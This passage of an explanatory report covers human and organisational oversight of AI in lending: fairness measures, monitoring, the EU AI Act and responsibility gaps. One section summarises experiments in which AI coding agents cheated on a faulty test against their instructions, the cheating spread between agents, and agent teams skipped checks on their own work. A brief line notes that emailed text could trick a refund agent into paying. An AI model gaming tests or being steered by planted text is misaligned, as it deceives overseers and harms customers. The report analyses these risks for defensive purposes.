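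Each participant did the first round without AI. In later rounds, simulated AI recommendations treated both groups equally, moderately favoured one group or recommended candidates from only one group. The researchers based the moderate level on how three real language models ranked résumés. For some participants, the bias matched American stereotypes by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status jobs. For the rest, the bias was reversed.

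Participants showed no significant preference for either group without AI or with even-handed AI advice. When the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, white candidates took two of the three places in 90% of rounds. When it recommended only the other group, that group did so in about 91%. Three places can't divide evenly between two groups, so these percentages exaggerate the effect on each person, but the difference between equally qualified people was still very large. When the AI recommended only white candidates, about 95% of them and 55% of the others reached the shortlist, compared with about 75% of each group without AI.

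Some conditions reduced the effect, but none removed it. Participants were less biased than the AI only when its bias was extreme, and then only slightly. When the AI moderately favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, preferring them in 74% of cases, participants preferred them in 75%.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their choices then went against stereotypes about 13 percentage points more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result also covers all rounds, including those without AI, so it is weak evidence that such a test protects people against a biased system.

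Participants who called the AI's advice unimportant also resisted it in some rounds. Extreme bias that matched the stereotype changed their choices by about 4 percentage points on average, but extreme bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. The analysis was exploratory. One plausible explanation is that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. For example, an officer may suspect a system that refuses applicants with foreign names, but probably would not suspect one that ignores second jobs.

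People may have followed the AI so much more here than in the European experiment because Wilson and colleagues made the main candidates equally qualified, which left participants with little else to go on. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score. If this explanation is right, a biased credit score will influence officers most in borderline cases, where a biased decision is also hardest to recognise.

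### Choosing a measure of fairness

Reviewers can pass on a system's bias or add their own, so testing the system alone is not enough. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend also testing the decisions people make with its help. The lender should therefore compare the final answers applicants received as well as their scores.

The comparison needs a definition of fairness. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) distinguishes individual fairness, which gives people with the same attributes similar predictions, from group fairness, which gives different groups proportionally similar outcomes. A scoring system that never receives an applicant's sex will treat a man and a woman with identical files the same way, but it can still refuse more women if it miscounts second wages.

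Group measures can also conflict with each other. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in group A but 400 in group B would repay it. These figures exaggerate the number of bad loans to make the arithmetic easy.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 420 of 600 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
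| Approved, out of those who would not repay | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Would repay, out of those approved | 420 of 500 (84%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

A consumer group could call this system unfair because of the first row, and the lender could defend it with the second and third. If the lender equalises approval rates by accepting 100 more people from group B, half of whom would repay, it will approve 83% of reliable borrowers in group B but only 70% in group A. Repayment among approved borrowers in group B will fall from 70% to 66%, further below group A's.

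The last row depends on the others:

share of approved borrowers who repay = rt ÷ [rt + (1 − r)w]

If a lending system approves the same share of reliable borrowers in two groups, and the same share of unreliable borrowers, but one group has a larger share of people who would repay, then the share of approved borrowers who would repay must also differ between the groups, unless the system never approves a bad loan. A more accurate system reduces this conflict between measures of fairness, but engineers can't remove it from a system that still makes mistakes.

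Each measure reflects a different view of what the lender owes people. Equal approval rates spread credit more evenly but may put some borrowers into debts they can't pay. Equal treatment of reliable borrowers avoids that but allows a gap in approvals, even if past discrimination helped cause the difference in repayment. Equal repayment among approved borrowers means that approval predicts repayment equally well in both groups, but it can leave reliable people in one group with a worse chance of a loan.

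The choice also depends on what the lender can measure. It has no repayment records for the people it refuses, so it can't calculate the middle two rows directly. It could estimate them by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, but this could lose money and harm some of those borrowers.

Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre first tried to correct their system for gender and nationality together, but could not reach satisfactory fairness scores for both. They removed both inputs instead, and the banking model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. They did not check these figures on separate data, so both may be too high. At a real lender, a drop of that size would mean more bad loans or wrongful refusals, and someone would have to justify accepting it.

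### Who may see the sensitive data

To use any group measure, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Its forms may already record sex and age, but EU data protection law gives extra protection to data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 4a, added to the AI Act in July 2026, allows some companies to use these data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and that the company must restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

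Legal summaries differ on whether a deployer of a high-risk system, such as the lender, may rely on this rule. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists providers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other systems, but not deployers of high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rule applies to deployers only in narrowly defined high-impact situations, which might include lending. The vendor therefore has the clearer right to use the data, but it may never see the officers' final decisions. The lender should settle whether it may rely on the rule before it asks anyone about their ethnic origin.

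Loan officers don't need to see applicants' demographic data. An analyst outside the credit department could keep it in a separate file, match it to decisions by application number and report only totals. Applicants should be free not to answer, but the totals may then mislead, because the people the lender has treated worst may trust it least and decline to answer. After deleting the individual answers, the lender should keep the totals so that a regulator can check its findings.

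### Who sets the threshold and acts on it

Somebody also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Since 1978, US hiring guidelines have treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Approval rates of 40% and 50% would just pass that test, while the shortlisting rates of 55% and 95% would clearly fail it. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish similar ratios for hiring tools but sets no pass mark.

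Statistical significance can't replace this decision. With 50,000 applicants in each group, a gap of one percentage point would be statistically significant even if the lender considered it minor. With 50 in each group, a ten-point gap would usually not be significant even if it were real. An analyst who makes 20 separate comparisons at the 5% level also has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no gap exists. A breach of the threshold should therefore lead to an investigation before any change to the system.

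The AI Act does not specify which fairness measure to use. Corrêa and colleagues note that the word "fairness" appears only five times in the Act and that the binding articles never define it. They add that the provider, which designs the technical oversight measures, may know little about where and on whom a deployer will use the system. If nobody at the lender chooses a fairness measure, the vendor's engineers or the analyst will in effect choose one by deciding what to report.

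The lender's chief executive should choose the measure and answer to the board for it, because choosing it means weighing applicants' interests against one another and against the lender's losses. She should first hear from complaints staff, the chief risk officer and people from the affected groups. The authority record should state which measure she chose, which ones she rejected and why. It might also require the analyst to report any approval gap above five percentage points among at least 1,600 comparable applicants in each group. The chief risk officer would then have 30 days to explain the gap, get it corrected or suspend the system. Without that deadline and the chief risk officer's power to act, the analyst could report the same gap every quarter without anyone correcting it.

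### When individual judgement is fair

Some people defend human review because a person can respond to circumstances that a general rule leaves out. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and extends her deadlines. They argue that such empathy can make a decision fairer, and that human oversight also makes somebody answerable for it. An officer who phones the applicant with two jobs to ask about her other wage is considering her individual circumstances, which equal approval rates cannot guarantee.

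Officers who review a lending system's refusals may not give every applicant the same attention. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. Officers look harder at applicants who remind them of themselves, and overturn 30 of these refusals in one group and 15 in the other. All 45 overrides are correct, so the lender makes fewer mistakes, but 70 wrongful refusals remain in one group and 85 in the other, a gap that did not exist before the review. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists promoting fairness among the effects of effective human oversight. A lender that counted only corrected errors could wrongly conclude that its oversight had this effect.

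The lender can let officers keep using individual judgement and still check how they use it. It could tell them to override for reasons the system can't take into account, such as a payslip it misread, and to record the reason each time. The analyst could then compare overrides, phone calls and requests for more documents across groups. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. The Joint Research Centre did not test whether any of these measures works. If an officer sees four applicants a day from the smaller group, their personal figures would mostly reflect chance for months.

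Officers may contribute more by finding causes than by watching for gaps. If an officer notices one missing wage and escalates it, the analyst can search for every refused applicant who listed a second employer, and the lender can reopen those cases without waiting 96 days for a gap to appear in the totals.

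## Keeping a system reliable after approval

When the vendor corrects its model to count second wages, the lender gets a different system from the one its chief executive approved. The correction is welcome, but it may have changed other scores, and nobody at the lender has tested the new version. An approval covers one model, used in one way on certain kinds of cases, and each of these can change without anyone updating the approval.

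Jenkins and colleagues treat much of this as unsettled for AI agents. They ask when certifying an agent once is enough, who checks whether its performance declines afterwards, who may revoke an approval, and what evidence would justify granting it again. The lender needs provisional answers to these questions before researchers settle them.

### Why approval goes out of date

A model can become less accurate without being changed, because the applicants change. Engineers call this drift. Suppose the scoring system is wrong about 20% of applicants with several employers and 4% of everyone else. If 5% of applicants have several employers, the overall error rate is 4.8%. If a local factory closes and that share rises to 15%, the error rate rises to 6.4%.

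The vendor may also update the model, and an update that lowers the overall error rate can still harm a minority. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 4% to 2.6% for applicants with one employer, but raises it from 20% to 30% for applicants with several employers. With the original mix of applicants, the overall error rate falls to about 4%, so the vendor can truthfully announce an improvement.

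People also start to use a system differently. Loan officers who rarely find a mistake may stop opening payslips, so the review that the chief executive relied on gets weaker. The credit department may begin using the score to set interest rates, which nobody tested. (Some changes of this kind can also turn the lender into the provider under the AI Act.)

Finally, the lender may connect a system to new tools. Suppose technical staff let the refund agent read the complaints department's email so that it can find receipts. Anyone who can email the department can now send the agent text, including text written to trick it into paying. The trial on last year's complaints couldn't have revealed this risk because the agent had no access to email then.

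### A monitoring cycle for the lender

Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as comparing a system with benchmarks such as performance thresholds. The lender can turn this into a cycle of seven steps, each assigned to a named person.

Suppose the vendor replaces the scoring model on Tuesday night without telling anyone. Every morning, the lender's software rescores the same 500 old applications with known scores. An unchanged model should give each application the same score as before, so any difference suggests that someone has changed the system.

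| Step | What happens on Wednesday | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Software rescores the 500 files at 6:00 | Risk analyst, who chose the files |
| Threshold | 31 recommendations differ, and the limit is zero | Chief risk officer, who set the limit |
| Alert | Software phones the manager on duty, then her deputy if she doesn't answer within 15 minutes | Technical manager, who tests the alert monthly |
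| Response | She confirms that the lender's own staff changed nothing | Operations manager on duty |
| Pause | She suspends the system, and officers decide loans by hand | Operations manager on duty |
| Investigation | The vendor explains the update, and the analyst tests it on 2,000 past files | Risk analyst, with the vendor's engineers |
| Renewed approval | The new version gets approval, new limits or a refusal | Chief executive, after hearing the chief risk officer |

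This test detects changes in the model but not in the applicants, so the lender also has to monitor live results. Suppose it normally refuses 30% of 2,000 applications a week. Chance alone moves the refusal rate by about one percentage point in a typical week (one standard deviation). An alert set at two points from normal would go off by chance two or three times a year, and one set at three points about once in seven years. People learn to ignore an alert that often goes off by chance, but a wide threshold misses real problems.

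Overall figures can also hide the problem the lender is looking for. If 100 of the 2,000 applicants have several employers, and an update doubles their refusal rate from 30% to 60%, the lender refuses 30 more people. The overall rate rises only to 31.5%, which triggers neither alert. But among those 100 applicants, a rise of 30 points is more than six times the usual variation. The analyst therefore needs separate thresholds for the groups where the system has known weaknesses.

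The lender can realistically pause the system only if its staff can process applications without it. Reviewing 2,000 applications a week at ten minutes each takes about nine full-time officers. If the lender has cut its staff to four, the manager may hesitate to suspend the system because applicants would wait weeks for an answer. The contract could give her another option by requiring the vendor to restore the previous version on request.

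### Approving changes before they happen

Repeating the whole approval for every update would delay useful corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes an alternative for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again.

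A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, and they must keep the device within its intended use.

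One of the agency's invented examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original device. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it and tell users. But if the new model can also predict instability in advance, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

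A manufacturer has to follow the method in its plan as well as keep to the changes listed there. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but judges the result against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new submission even though the plan listed the change.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparing it only with the previous version would miss a slow decline. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could all pass and together lose ten points.

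The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the product. The guidance's examples are hypothetical, so they explain the procedure without showing whether patients do better under it.

The lender could put a similar plan in its contract. The vendor could retrain the model every quarter on new repayment records and would test each new version on 2,000 files, including 300 from people with several employers. Neither group's error rate could be more than one point higher than it was in the version the chief executive first approved. The vendor would give two weeks' notice and keep the old version ready. A new data source or a new type of loan would still need her approval.

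### What the AI Act requires after sale

Unlike the FDA's plans, which cover changes before they are made, Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act cover systems already in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the vendor must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for credit scoring.

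The lender holds much of the useful data, since only it knows which refusals its officers reversed. Article 26 requires it to pass relevant information to the vendor. But Article 72 doesn't require the vendor to warn the lender before an update, so the lender should make that warning a term of the contract.

The Act has a brief provision similar to the FDA's plans, under which a change covered by the original conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. But vendors of credit-scoring systems do their own assessments, so a vendor can in effect approve its own list of future changes. The FDA's version is stronger because an outside body reviews the list first.

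Article 73 covers serious incidents, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* describes as malfunctions or incidents that lead directly or indirectly to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The vendor must report such an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. According to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, it must do so as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning a breach that harms people in several EU countries. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*.

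The duty under Article 73 probably begins for credit scoring in December 2027, because lawmakers postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. Some guides still give the starting date as August 2026.

One wrongful refusal is probably not a serious incident, but several hundred that fall mainly on women might be if they amount to unlawful discrimination. Reporting therefore depends on the monitoring that Article 72 requires, because a vendor that never looks at the totals may never learn of anything to report.

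A report within 15 days also comes too late to replace the lender's own pause. It mainly helps other people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of the duty to report. If ten lenders use the same model and each sees a handful of odd refusals, an authority that receives reports from all ten could spot the pattern before any lender does.

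### Long chains and shared blind spots

Monitoring individual steps can give a misleading picture of an agent's reliability. Suppose the refund agent takes 20 steps to settle a complaint, such as finding the account, reading the fee history and choosing an amount. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

At 400 complaints a day, about 73 would include at least one failed step. For the agent to complete all 20 steps in 99% of cases, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

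Real agents may do better or worse than this. A later step may correct an earlier one, and some failures do no harm. Failures may also cluster in the same difficult complaints. If every step failed on the same 1% of complaints, the agent would handle the other 99% without failure. The lender can't work out from the success rate of each step whether finished refunds are right, so it should measure that directly.

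Clustered failures, by contrast, make added checks less effective. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they have identical blind spots, 20% still get past both, and the second check the lender paid for catches nothing new.

Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If *m* is the share of errors that each check misses, *c* is the share that neither can detect, and they otherwise miss errors independently, the share that both miss is:

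c + (m − c)² ÷ (1 − c)

If each check misses 20% of errors (*m*), including 10% of all errors that a shared blind spot hides from both (*c*), and the checks are otherwise independent, about 11% of errors get past both. That is nearly three times the 4% that would get past two fully independent checks. A loan officer and a second AI model that both read the broker's file share such a blind spot, and a more accurate second model wouldn't remove it.

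### When nobody in a team of agents checks the whole

A lender might try to improve reliability by dividing work among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In each team, one agent managed the project and gave each of the eight coding agents a part of the software to write. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs in a typical setting.

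In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs to an average of $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately chose goals that could not both be met, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation.

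Teams of agents usually made less safe choices than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams' detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than single agents'. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A lender therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

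The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
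| Team with a written safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +32 | +9 |

The gains from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news could be due to chance. The lead was one of the coding agents, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Neither telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. The lender's responsibility matrix names one accountable person for a similar reason.

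Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete software less often, so they found fewer problems, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't assign them, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

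Because the two goals conflicted, teams that caught more sepsis cases generally spent more money. The safety lead may have made the team more cautious without making its software better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A safety lead among refund agents might similarly prevent wrong payments by holding up many correct ones.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Teams can also fail because agents learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. An agent could report the fault or cheat, against its instructions, by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer.

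Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Lone agents also cheated more often when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, with 30 of 68 doing so.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

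Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the other agents. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

These results weaken the assumption that agents make mistakes independently. Suppose one refund agent labels a goodwill payment as a bank error, and the payment software accepts it. Other agents that read the record of accepted refunds may copy the label. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Similarly, the lender could add a payment approved by the software to the shared record as an example only after an officer has checked it.

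### From experimental tasks to workplaces

The researchers in both studies deliberately created conflicts. Srinivasan and colleagues gave agents goals that they couldn't meet together. Vaid gave agents a test they couldn't pass honestly and, in most experiments, planted the first cheat. Agents can usually succeed honestly in real work, so a lender shouldn't expect 94% of its refund agents to cheat. But conflicting goals are common in offices. For example, it may be impossible to meet a target of thirty files an hour and catch every mistake.

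The choice of models also limits how far these results generalize. Fourteen of Vaid's 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and some of those still behaved less safely in teams. Neither study included human workers, so we can't tell from them whether a safety lead would improve a team of loan officers.

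The experiments give good reason to test agents in the team they will work in, since tests of single agents missed both problems. The lender could run its refund agents together on last year's complaints, with payments switched off and one faulty rule planted in the software. It should repeat this test whenever the supplier changes the model, because different models often produced very different results in these experiments.

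## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

Testing and monitoring reduce the number of wrong refunds and refusals, but some will still reach customers. Suppose the refund agent fails in a way nobody has seen before and a customer loses money, even though the managers set sensible limits, the supplier tested the model and an officer read the samples on time. The customer can reasonably ask for the money, for an explanation and for someone to admit fault. Different people may owe her each of these, and some philosophers think that in such a case nobody is at fault.

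### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this view its name. His argument has six steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator is responsible while the machine does what its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else.
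3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Society can't manage without these machines.
6. Some harms will therefore occur for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child. Matthias does not regard such errors as product defects, because learning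 by trial and error requires them.

### How well the premises hold

The condition of knowledge and control is plausible, but much depends on what a person has to know. Matthias asks whether anyone could predict the machine's specific behaviour. Thompson's test for public officials is only whether they should have expected mistakes of that kind. By that test, the nine wrong accounts in the refund agent's trial were warning enough, even though nobody could predict which customers the agent would confuse. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will avoid any particular error. That seems too quick, because a manager who knows the error rate can lower the refund limit, add a check or decide not to use the agent.

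The premise about learning describes the lifts better than it describes the scoring system. The lender's model stays the same between updates, so the vendor can test the version that will assess applicants. A fixed neural network is still hard to interpret, as Matthias stresses. AI agents can pick up new habits from one another's records without any change to the underlying model, as they did in Vaid's experiments. The refund agent therefore fits the premise better than the scoring system does, though neither is completely unpredictable.

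As for supervision, checking every refund would defeat the purpose of the agent, but the lender can still control it through limits set beforehand.

The weakest premise in the lender's case is that society can't manage without learning machines. Matthias had planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis in mind, but nobody needs an AI agent to refund late fees. If the lender adopts one to save on wages, it has full control over the choice to take that risk.

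Matthias's conclusion also goes further than his premises support, because he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. A lack of control may make blame unfair, but a legislature can still require a firm to pay for harm it did not control. His argument supports only a narrower gap, limited to harms that nobody could reasonably have expected and that happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

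### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Matthias had described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | The agent harms a customer in a way nobody could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A loan officer can't tell an applicant why the system refused her |
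| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A welfare office uses a contractor's software, and the contractor won't reveal how it works |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The vendor's engineers care about accuracy and think the effect on borrowers is someone else's concern |

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A screen that lists the reasons for a score would help the officer explain a refusal, but it wouldn't make the vendor's engineers care about borrowers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that even a bureaucracy using simple software, with no machine learning, can produce these gaps through the problem of many hands.

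Some philosophers accept that AI can leave nobody to blame but deny that this is new or troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is culpable, and people accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly accept AI if it reduced the total risk and kept the risk to each person as low as technology allows. They would regard any accident that still happened as a misfortune for which nobody needs to be blamed.

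Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but not yet for AI. A wrong refund after a careful trial doesn't need a culprit, just as some bridge collapses don't. But their objection is strong in the lender's case, because until a court or regulator says how many trial cases are enough, the lender can call almost any trial careful.

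### When blame falls on the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame, and it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its central term from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator becomes a moral crumple zone when she takes the blame for the failure of a system she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

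Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a critical tank, and the plant's managers had let problems with a clogged pipe continue for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that attention stayed on them rather than on the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

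Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a publicised accident. If a newspaper reported the wrongful loan refusal the next morning, people might know only that the loan officer had clicked "accept".

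### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the driver when a crash was imminent. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact.

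In its full report, the NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip and that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators also found serious failings at the company:

- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, without fully replacing it.
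- About five months before the crash, it had started sending out one operator per car instead of two.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.
- The test unit had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

The NTSB noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that Uber had not guarded against this. Even so, it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

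Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. In a March 2019 letter, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reported. The letter also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, according to Meyer (2019), in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) adds that her lawyers disputed the account of her phone use, saying she had been reading work messages on a different phone. They also said Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out alone.

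*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of lessons from past disasters for AI, calls the crash a moral crumple zone. The label fits only in part, because Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view of the road and probably enough time, which gave her more control than Elish's definition suggests. It does fit in that Uber had removed several safeguards and faced no charge, while the employee left as the last safeguard was convicted. Those safeguards were also practical. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and changed its radar so that the Volvo's braking could stay on.

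A loan officer who never opens the payslips may likewise deserve some blame, but that doesn't excuse the manager who gave her two minutes to review each file.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Employees who had no decision to make can also be blamed. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The doctors treated AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. In management, AI directed the work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and the five workers interviewed, who included a loan officer and two branch managers, had to explain the results to customers.

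Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker still answers for a decision after the authority to make it has moved to the AI system. They conclude that these workers need reasons they can give customers and alternatives they can offer them. An officer who can only report a score of 41 can't tell the applicant with two jobs that a second payslip might change the result.

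The study can't show how common the problem is. Each type of AI system came from a different industry, so the interviews also can't separate the effect of the system's role from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital.

Experiments suggest that people shift responsibility towards the human even without pressure from an employer. In Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues' *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), about 1,800 participants across four experiments read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team was a person and an AI system for some participants, and two people for others. Nothing in the scenarios suggested that either member was more at fault.

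Participants held the person 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system. They did so both when judging somebody else and when imagining themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to deflect blame. The results suggest this was because participants saw the AI system as less free to choose its actions.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, and imagining a mistake is different from facing an angry customer after one. The scenarios also focused on two teammates, so they can't show how people would judge a vendor or a senior manager. But the pattern gives the lender a reason to investigate before accepting a loan officer's statement that a wrongful refusal was her fault.

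### Owing an explanation without being at fault

Baum and colleagues argue that someone must answer for an unforeseeable harm, even if blame is often unfair. Under their anticipatory oversight, a person sets an agent's terms in advance. They propose strict moral answerability, which means that this person owes an explanation for harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong.

Suppose the refund agent sends a letter to a customer's registered address. Her former partner still lives there, opens it and learns about a loan she had kept private. The operations manager had written careful rules about confidentiality, and nothing like this had happened in the trial. Does the manager have anything to answer for?

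The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable for an action only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. On this account the manager is not answerable, because she didn't know about the former partner and so had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues reply, using a distinction drawn by co-author Maximilian Kiener, that she had an earlier opportunity because she could take precautions against breaches of confidentiality in general. Her role required her to guard against that type of harm, and performing that duty well didn't release her from it.

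Being answerable in this sense is different from being to blame. The customer may demand reasons, and the manager has several possible replies:

- She can justify what happened by showing that the agent acted rightly.
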